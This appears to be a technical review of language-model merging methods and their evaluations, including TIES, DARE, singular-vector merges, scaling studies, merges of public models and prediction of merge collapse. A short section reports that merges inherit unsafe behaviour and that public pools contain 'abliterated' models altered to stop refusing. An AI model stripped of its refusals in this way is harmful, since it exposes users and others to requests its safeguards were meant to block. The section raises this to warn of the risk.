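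Without validation data, TIES scored 69.7 on T5-base, compared with 73.2 for Task Arithmetic. The gap may be larger, because the task-by-task scores in the paper's appendix average 73.9 for Task Arithmetic, which would equal TIES's score with tuning. TIES probably scored lower because Yadav and colleagues chose the fixed settings on the (IA)³ models, and those settings do not suit every fully fine-tuned model. On T5-large, for example, the best λ for merging all seven tasks was 1.7. Someone who merges downloaded models without test data can't assume that TIES is the better choice.

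All the methods got worse as Yadav and colleagues added tasks. They merged between two and seven of the T5-large models, trying up to ten combinations of each size. With two models, TIES and Task Arithmetic both scored nearly as well as the separate models, while simple averaging lost about 10%. With all seven, TIES kept about 87% of the separate models' average score, Task Arithmetic 83% and simple averaging 67%.

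Yadav and colleagues also tested the merged T5 models on six held-out tasks. TIES averaged 35.3 with T5-base and 40.4 with T5-large, while the next-best method, RegMean, averaged 34.3 and 36.0. These results are weak evidence of generalization. All six tasks are multiple-choice, and random guessing would average about 35. The T5-base model fine-tuned on a single dataset, QuaRTz, averaged 37.4, higher than any T5-base merge. On five of the six tasks, nearly every score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each task used only 32 examples. If so, the averages would have a standard error of about three points.

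TIES did better at producing a starting point for further training, which is how ColD Fusion uses merging. Yadav and colleagues merged BERT models trained on seven language tasks and fine-tuned the result on an eighth. On RTE, starting from the TIES merge gave a score of 80.1, compared with 78.3 from a Task Arithmetic merge, 75.8 from a simple average and 66.4 from the original BERT. TIES also scored highest on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, at 88.0. On WNLI, a small reasoning dataset, it scored 54.9, slightly below the original BERT's 56.3.

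### How much depends on the signs?

To see how much each step contributes, Yadav and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the scores on validation data.

| | T5-base | (IA)³ on T0-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without electing a sign | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Counting trimmed values as zeros in the mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without tuning λ (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

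Electing a sign adds only 1.4 and 1.1 points. The largest gains come from leaving zeros out of the mean and from tuning λ, both of which affect the size of the merged changes. The gain from tuning λ for (IA)³ is puzzling, because Yadav and colleagues found λ = 1 to be among the best values when they searched for fixed settings on the same eleven models.

In a separate test, Yadav and colleagues randomly reversed the signs of some of the changes in each individual (IA)³ model. Reversing changes among the largest 20% or 30% made performance collapse, and the more they reversed, the worse it got. Reversing changes among the remaining 70% or 80% had little effect. They conclude on their poster that "Sign is more important than Size", but the test doesn't separate the two, because reversing a larger change also moves the parameter further. Reversing a change of 0.9 moves the parameter by 1.8,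 while reversing a change of 0.01 moves it by 0.02. The result shows that the large changes need to have the right sign, and it supports trimming the small ones.

Yadav and colleagues trained a multitask (IA)³ model on all eleven tasks, noted whether each parameter had gone up or down, and used those signs in TIES instead of the elected ones. The merged model scored 72.0, compared with 66.4 for ordinary TIES, an average of 71.4 for the separate models, and 73.1 for the multitask model. The separately trained models therefore contain most of what a good merged model needs, and much of TIES's shortfall on these tasks comes from electing the wrong signs.

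This is an upper bound for TIES, but it is impractical. Getting the signs requires gathering all the data and doing the multitask training that merging is supposed to avoid, and that training already produces a better model. Yadav and colleagues also tried training the multitask model on only 32 examples from each task. When they started from the average of the eleven models, TIES improved from 66.4 to 67.7, less than a quarter of the possible gain. When they started from scratch, it reached 66.5.

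### DARE

TIES trims the smallest changes because they seem to matter least. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that dropping changes at random often works better. Their method, DARE (Drop And REscale), sets each change to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If it drops 90% of the changes, the rest become ten times as large. A linear layer's output is a sum over its weights, so the enlarged changes make up for the dropped ones and the expected output stays the same. Trimming by size doesn't guarantee this, because many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large effect.

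With DARE, Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes in many models with little loss, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model. DARE only prepares the task vectors, so the user still needs another method to merge them. With Task Arithmetic, the expected parameters of the merged model are the same with or without DARE, so it isn't obvious why dropping changes should reduce interference. The measured gains are uneven. On eight language tasks with BERT and RoBERTa, DARE added an average of 0.84 points to TIES, 0.36 to Task Arithmetic and nothing to RegMean. Yu and colleagues also used TIES to merge three 13-billion-parameter models for instructions, mathematics and code. Adding DARE raised the merged model's instruction-following score from 65.9 to 72.5 but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.6 to 58.0.

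DARE also fails when fine-tuning has changed the parameters a lot. Yu and colleagues took a coding model built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with much more training on code, and measured how its parameters had changed from Llama 2. Dropping 10% of those changes cut its score on a coding test from 63.4 to zero.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, derived a formula that helps predict such failures. If a fraction q of the changes survives, the damage relative to the effect of the whole update is about (1 − q)/(qρ), where ρ compares the update's effect on the model's output probabilities with the effect of the same changes with random signs. For five versions of Olmo-3-7B trained by reinforcement learning, ρ averaged about 600, so dropping 90% of the changes should do about 1.5% damage. For the same model's supervised fine-tuning stages, which moved the parameters much further,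 ρ was only about 3, and the predicted damage is larger than the update's whole effect. The formula was accurate to within about a factor of two wherever DARE worked, but Shiromani tested it only on single models, not on merges.

### Singular-vector methods

TIES and DARE treat each parameter separately, but a layer's output depends on its weights in combination. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs. Task 1 always supplies equal inputs, such as (1, 1), and fine-tuning on it changes the weights by (1, 1). Task 2 supplies opposite inputs, such as (1, −1), and changes the weights by (0.9, −0.9). Adding the changes gives (1.9, 0.1), which preserves both tasks exactly, because the unit's output still rises by 2 on task 1 and by 1.8 on task 2, as it did in the separate models. TIES finds a sign conflict at the second weight and elects the positive sign. Without trimming, its result is (0.95,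 1), which changes the output on task 2 by −0.05 instead of 1.8 and so erases what that model learned.

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, look for interference between such patterns. They treat the changes to each layer as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of components. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output, with a strength called its singular value. Only a few components matter much for accuracy. In one image model, keeping only 3% of them lowered average accuracy by just 1.5%. Two tasks interfere when their components use overlapping directions.

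For T tasks, TSV-Merge keeps the strongest 1/T of each task's components. It then adjusts their directions as little as possible to make them all perpendicular, and adds the components back together. Like TIES, it discards weak changes and then resolves conflicts, but it doesn't elect a sign for each parameter, so no task has changes discarded for having the opposite sign.

Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025), in *No Task Left Behind*, address a different problem. When several tasks are alike, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers, the directions they share dominate the sum of the changes, and the merged model does worse on less typical tasks. The paper's method, Iso-C, adds the task matrices, decomposes the sum and gives every component the same strength. Marczak and colleagues call this isotropic merging, a name Matena and Raffel had used for simple averaging.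 A second version, Iso-CTS, replaces the weakest shared components with ones specific to each task. They compared both methods with TIES on image classification.

| | Smaller CLIP, 8 tasks | Smaller CLIP, 20 tasks | Larger CLIP, 8 tasks | Larger CLIP, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 75.1 | 63.4 | 86.9 | 75.7 |
| TSV-Merge | 85.9 | 77.1 | 93.0 | 87.7 |
| Iso-C | 86.3 | 75.5 | 94.2 | 87.6 |
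| Iso-CTS | 86.2 | 78.1 | 94.7 | 90.1 |
| Separate models | 92.8 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 |

The improvement over TIES is between 6 and 15 points, and Iso-CTS comes within about a point of the separate models with the larger model and eight tasks. But both papers tested only image models. On large language models, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods of this kind generally brought no gain. TSV-Merge did best in the OLMo-3-7B test of ACTMat, however, so the evidence is mixed.

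## Does merging still work with many tasks, large models and models made by strangers?

Most of the tests so far merged about a dozen or fewer small models trained by one team and scored the result mainly on tasks those models had already learned. A community would produce more models, build them on larger base models, and train them without a common plan. Later studies have tested merging under these conditions.

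### New combinations of skills

In *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* (2024), Tam, Kant and colleagues from Raffel's group question the usual practice of testing a merged model on tasks its constituent models can already do. Anyone who has a model for a task can use that model, so a merged model that does the task slightly worse saves only storage. Merging would offer more if it allowed compositional generalization, the ability to solve a new task that needs skills learned by different constituent models. The team compared eight merging methods on this ability.

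For images, the team used pictures sorted into 24 categories and six styles. Each of 24 models learned one category in one style, such as birds in photographs or fruit in quick drawings. The team tested the merged model on the other 120 combinations, such as birds in sketches. For language, they trained five models on five different tasks, each in a different language, such as answering questions in English or summarizing text in Thai. They tested the merged model on the same tasks in other languages. The table gives scores for image classification and language.

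| | Images, held-in | Images, new combinations | Languages, held-in | Languages, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Simple averaging | 63.2 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Task Arithmetic | 62.8 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| TIES | 63.2 | 60.7 | 47.6 | 17.5 |
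| Multitask training | 78.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 18.8 |

On images, every merging method beat the base model on new combinations, but by about two points at most. Multitask training made the model worse at them. On the held-in tasks, however, the best merge achieved only about a third of multitask training's gain over the base model. The team also merged versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Most of the merged generators matched their prompts slightly better than the multitask one did, on both held-in tasks and new combinations.

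Across languages, RegMean and MaTS had the best held-in scores of the merging methods but the worst scores on new combinations. Most merging methods and multitask training did worse on new combinations than the untouched base model, so the problem is not unique to merging. Fisher merging scored highest on new combinations, but its held-in score was only about a point above the base model's. It had kept almost nothing the constituent models learned, so it is hard to credit it with combining their skills. The paper's figures for TIES conflict. The table above uses 17.5, from the compute comparison, but in the test of different λ values TIES scored between 20.0 and 26.1, always above the base model.

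The team also merged random subsets of the image classifiers. On held-in tasks, MaTS beat the base model by 15.8 points with two models but by only 5.7 with 23. On new combinations, scores tended to rise with more models. The simple average of two models scored 57.2, below the base model's 59.4, while ten models scored 60.3 and 23 scored 60.6. Tam and colleagues think that more models bring more interference but also a wider range of skills. Averaging more models also shrinks each one's changes, which pulls the merged model back towards the base. That could explain the rise from 57.2 to 59.4, but not the further gain of about a point.

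Task Arithmetic scored low on images partly because of how the team searched for λ. Simply averaging 24 models is equivalent to using a λ of about 0.04, but the smallest value they tried was 0.1. At λ = 0.5, held-in accuracy fell to 2.5%. Someone merging many models therefore needs either test data or a small λ.

### Larger models

Prateek Yadav, who led the work on TIES, studied the effect of model size as an intern at Google, without Raffel. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) used versions of Google's PaLM-2 language model with one billion to 64 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned a specialist for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, then merged two, four, six or eight specialists by simple averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES, or DARE followed by TIES. They repeated this with three random selections of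 specialists, for 384 merges in all.

Half of the merges started from plain PaLM-2, and the other half from a version that had already been instruction-tuned, which means fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. The table shows the results of merging all eight specialists with Task Arithmetic. A held-in score of 1 means the merged model matches the specialists, and a held-out score of 1 means it matches its base model on four other kinds of task.

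| | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-in tasks** | | | | |
| Merged, plain base | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Multitask, plain base | 0.87 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Merged, instruction-tuned base | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multitask, instruction-tuned base | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Held-out tasks** | | | | |
| Merged, plain base | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.35 |
| Multitask, plain base | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
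| Merged, instruction-tuned base | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Multitask, instruction-tuned base | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.05 |

Larger models merged better, but instruction tuning mattered more. The smallest merge built from an instruction-tuned base scored 0.86 on held-in tasks, while the largest built from a base without instruction tuning scored 0.67. Part of this difference may come from how Yadav and colleagues measured success. An instruction-tuned base may already do each task fairly well, so a merged model could come close to the specialists' scores while losing most of their improvement over the base.

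Merging beat multitask training on held-out tasks only with the 64-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned model. The merges scored 1.06 with six specialists and 1.09 or 1.10 with eight, compared with 1.05 for multitask training. This is the best evidence in the study for Raffel's proposal, but it is weak. There were only eight specialists to choose from, so the three random selections of eight were identical, and we can't tell how much the result would vary with other specialists. Multitask training also did unusually badly at this size. On held-in tasks, merging won only once, by 1.00 to 0.99, when Task Arithmetic combined two of the largest instruction-tuned models.

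With the largest instruction-tuned model, all four methods scored almost the same. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a large model has so many spare parameters that there is little interference left for the methods to reduce. But size alone did not even out the scores. When they merged eight specialists made from the plain 64-billion-parameter model, TIES scored 0.56 on held-in tasks and the other methods scored 0.67. With instruction tuning but only 24 billion parameters, simple averaging scored 0.77 and Task Arithmetic 0.92. The study did not test Fisher merging, RegMean or MaTS, which need extra data or statistics, so the finding may not apply to those methods.

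He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found broadly the same trends in *MergeBench*, for which they trained specialists in mathematics, coding, safety, instruction-following and multilingual understanding from public Llama and Gemma models. The best merges kept about 80% of the specialists' performance with plain base models of two or three billion parameters, and over 90% with eight or nine billion. Starting from instruction-tuned models helped here too, perhaps because the specialists then share more training before they separate. Multitask training was generally better at the five skills, but merging preserved more of the base model's other knowledge.

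### Models from strangers

He and colleagues trained their own specialists because the quality of models on Hugging Face varies widely and is hard to check. A community that merges its members' models would have to deal with that variation. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested merging on public models despite this problem. It used 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. These included an Italian model, a theorem prover, a home-automation assistant and a model for judging offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. Five of the 12 versions of the smallest Llama model were MergeBench specialists, so that group was less random than the others.

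The researchers merged up to 12 versions at a time and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. On average, a single fine-tuned version scored 1.11 points below its base model, and only a quarter of the versions beat their base model. The table shows how far the merged models scored above or below the base model, averaged over the four families.

| | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
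| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Task Arithmetic beat the base model in every merge of six or more models. It was the only basic method to give a reliable gain of any size, and that gain was only about a point. The researchers also tried Subspace Boosting, which strengthens the weaker components of the merged change. Adding it to Task Arithmetic gave a gain of 1.07 points with 12 models but a loss of 4.52 points with two.

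They conclude that Task Arithmetic usually beats the best single fine-tuned version as well, but their figures don't support this. In the same results, nine of the 12 versions of Qwen3 4B also beat the "best" version, which is impossible, so the reference score must be too low. The comparison with the base model does not have this problem.

Their Task Arithmetic is in effect simple averaging, because their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models and they set λ to 1. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular. The mean of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√n as long as each of them, so averaging 12 models moves the base model less than a third as far as one round of fine-tuning did. The merged model stays close to the base and gains a small benefit.

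TIES keeps the largest changes from shrinking in this way, but the researchers think those changes are often noise when the models are unrelated. TIES became less accurate as λ rose, so they set λ to 0.1, which left its merges close to the base model. Although they chose this value using the same benchmarks, TIES still gained almost nothing.

### Do the studies conflict?

The findings agree more than their headlines suggest, because the studies measured different things. Tam and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues measured how much a merged model kept of the original models' skills and how well it did on other tasks. The study of public models measured only general ability, not whether the merged model could still prove theorems or manage a home.

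The results on general ability are similar. A gain of 1.02 points over an average base score of 55.3 is about 2%. Merges of eight specialists based on the eight-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned PaLM-2 improved held-out scores by 2% to 4%. In both studies and in the image tests, adding models tended to help on tasks the models hadn't been trained on, while performance on the tasks they had been trained on fell most when the models were small or had no instruction tuning.

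The cross-language results look like an exception because that test was harder. A merged model had to take a task from one constituent model and apply it in a language that it might know from another. The PaLM-2 held-out tasks, such as completing sentences, did not require particular skills from two specialists, so improvement on them could come from general practice at following prompts. The PaLM-2 study is therefore weaker evidence of compositional generalization than its scores suggest.

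Studies disagree about how TIES compares with Task Arithmetic. TIES did about as well with instruction-tuned PaLM-2 models of eight billion parameters, but clearly worse with public models of similar size. The most likely reason is that one team had trained all the PaLM-2 specialists with similar settings, while the public models differed in data, training method and how far their parameters had moved. The public-model study also merged three medical and three mathematics versions of Qwen3. Merges of all six mostly did about as well in each field as merges of that field's three models. This suggests that clearly separate specialties interfere little with each other, but the study compared these merges only with other merges, so it doesn't show how much of the original specialists' skill survived.

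### Predicting a failed merge

Some merges lower scores by much more than a few points. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) averaged the task vectors of a mathematics model and a coding model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, and added half of that average to the base model. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 68.0 to 49.5.

They predict such failures with the score c√(I/K), where K is the number of models, c is the multiplier applied to the average task vector, and I is the variance between the models' changes to each parameter, averaged over the parameters. If the models' changes consist of a shared signal plus independent noise of variance I, averaging them leaves noise with standard deviation √(I/K), which c then multiplies. Computing the score takes minutes on an ordinary processor and doesn't require building or testing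 the merge.

Of 22 merges, seven failed badly and 15 did no harm. The score exceeded a fixed threshold for five of the failures and for none of the harmless merges. The team also predicted the results of 14 merges before testing them and got 12 right. The two wrong predictions were for merges that failed despite low scores, so a low score does not guarantee that a merge is safe.

Sign conflicts, which TIES tries to resolve, were more common in the harmless merges than in the harmful ones. One reason may be that counting sign conflicts ignores the size of the changes. Doubling every change doubles the score but leaves the number of sign conflicts the same. Contributors who train their models more heavily can also make them harder to merge. Lee and colleagues trained one model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts, and merging them became riskier as training went on. After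 further training at a higher learning rate, each model was better in its own field, but averaging them produced a model that scored 20.3 points below the base. The danger may be limited to heavily trained models, however, since the team checked 28 public pairs without a coding specialist and all of them scored below half the threshold.

The team's repair, PRISM, averages the changes and then removes those that are small compared with the interference in their layer. It raised the failed mathematics and coding merge to 67.8, almost the base model's score. But it did so by shrinking the merged change to 2.2% of its original size, and simply scaling the whole average down to that size worked about as well, scoring 68.1. PRISM did better on coding, with 65.9 on one test compared with 62.2 for simple scaling and 62.8 for the base model. It prevents the collapse but doesn't recover most of the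 specialist's skill, scoring 30.2 on a set of difficult mathematics problems compared with the mathematics model's 53.6.

### Unsafe constituent models

A merge can pass these tests and still be unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on a constituent model's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. They reduced the problem by tuning the merge with generated examples of safe behaviour and examples from each specialty. This again requires data, and someone has to decide what counts as safe.

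Unsafe models are easy to include in a merge. All four groups in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* contained at least one "abliterated" model, meaning one altered to stop it refusing requests. None of the 16 benchmarks measured refusals, so a merged model could have scored a point higher while becoming less safe. Lee and colleagues warn that their own score does not measure safety and that merged models need separate safety tests.

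Raffel and his colleagues see clear benefits to merging when it is difficult to mix training data in the right proportions, such as in safety training. A developer can separately train a model that specializes in safety and adjust its weight in the merge.

### Merging in released models

Command A, a language model that the Canadian company Cohere released in 2025, shows that merging can work in a commercial product. Cohere's teams trained specialist models separately and then merged them. Raffel and colleagues present the result as a success, with support for 23 languages and performance on business tasks that matched or beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent models of the time. This is good evidence that teams within an organisation can divide work by merging. But Cohere chose the base model, the data and the specialties, and could retrain a specialist that merged badly, so Command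 A provides little evidence about merging models made by strangers.

Raffel and colleagues also point to INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model trained on up to 14 groups of machines at once across three continents. Thirty independent providers supplied the computing power, and the project periodically merged the copies of the model during training. This is closer to a community effort, but the providers contributed computers to a common training run, not models they had designed and trained for their own purposes.

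### Raffel's account of the limits, and routing as an alternative

Raffel's own conclusions are mixed. In the December 2025 tutorial, he and his colleagues listed two open problems: merging only sometimes generalizes better than multitask training, and its disadvantage on held-in tasks grows with the number of models. Two months later, he said that after his lab failed to improve a general model with strangers' LoRA updates, it spent another year trying to use those updates to help fine-tune a model for a chosen task. That mostly failed too, because training a new LoRA on even a small dataset for the task was nearly always better. Individual updates did help on many tasks, and he pointed to another team's method for finding good ones when there is no data for the task.

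Raffel is still working on merging. In *Updates, August 2026*, Raffel (2026) announced a forthcoming paper that "aims to conclusively show" that merging works better than multitask training for instruction tuning. Such a result would strengthen the case for merging as a training method, but a team could use that method on its own data without outside contributors.

The tutorial's suggested alternatives include more modular architectures and routing, which keeps the specialists separate and chooses among them for each input. Raffel had studied routing with Muqeeth and colleagues in *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024). In their method, PHATGOOSE, each contributor trains an adapter such as a LoRA, freezes it, and then briefly trains a small gate to recognize inputs that suit the adapter. At each layer, the combined model compares each token, or piece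 of text, with the gates and uses the adapters that match best, so different parts of a sentence can use different specialists. PHATGOOSE outperformed earlier ways of routing among independently trained adapters and sometimes outperformed multitask training.

Routing avoids averaging conflicting changes, but it is less simple than merging. The system has to store every adapter, so it grows with each contribution. Contributors must also train and share a gate, which most adapters already online don't have.
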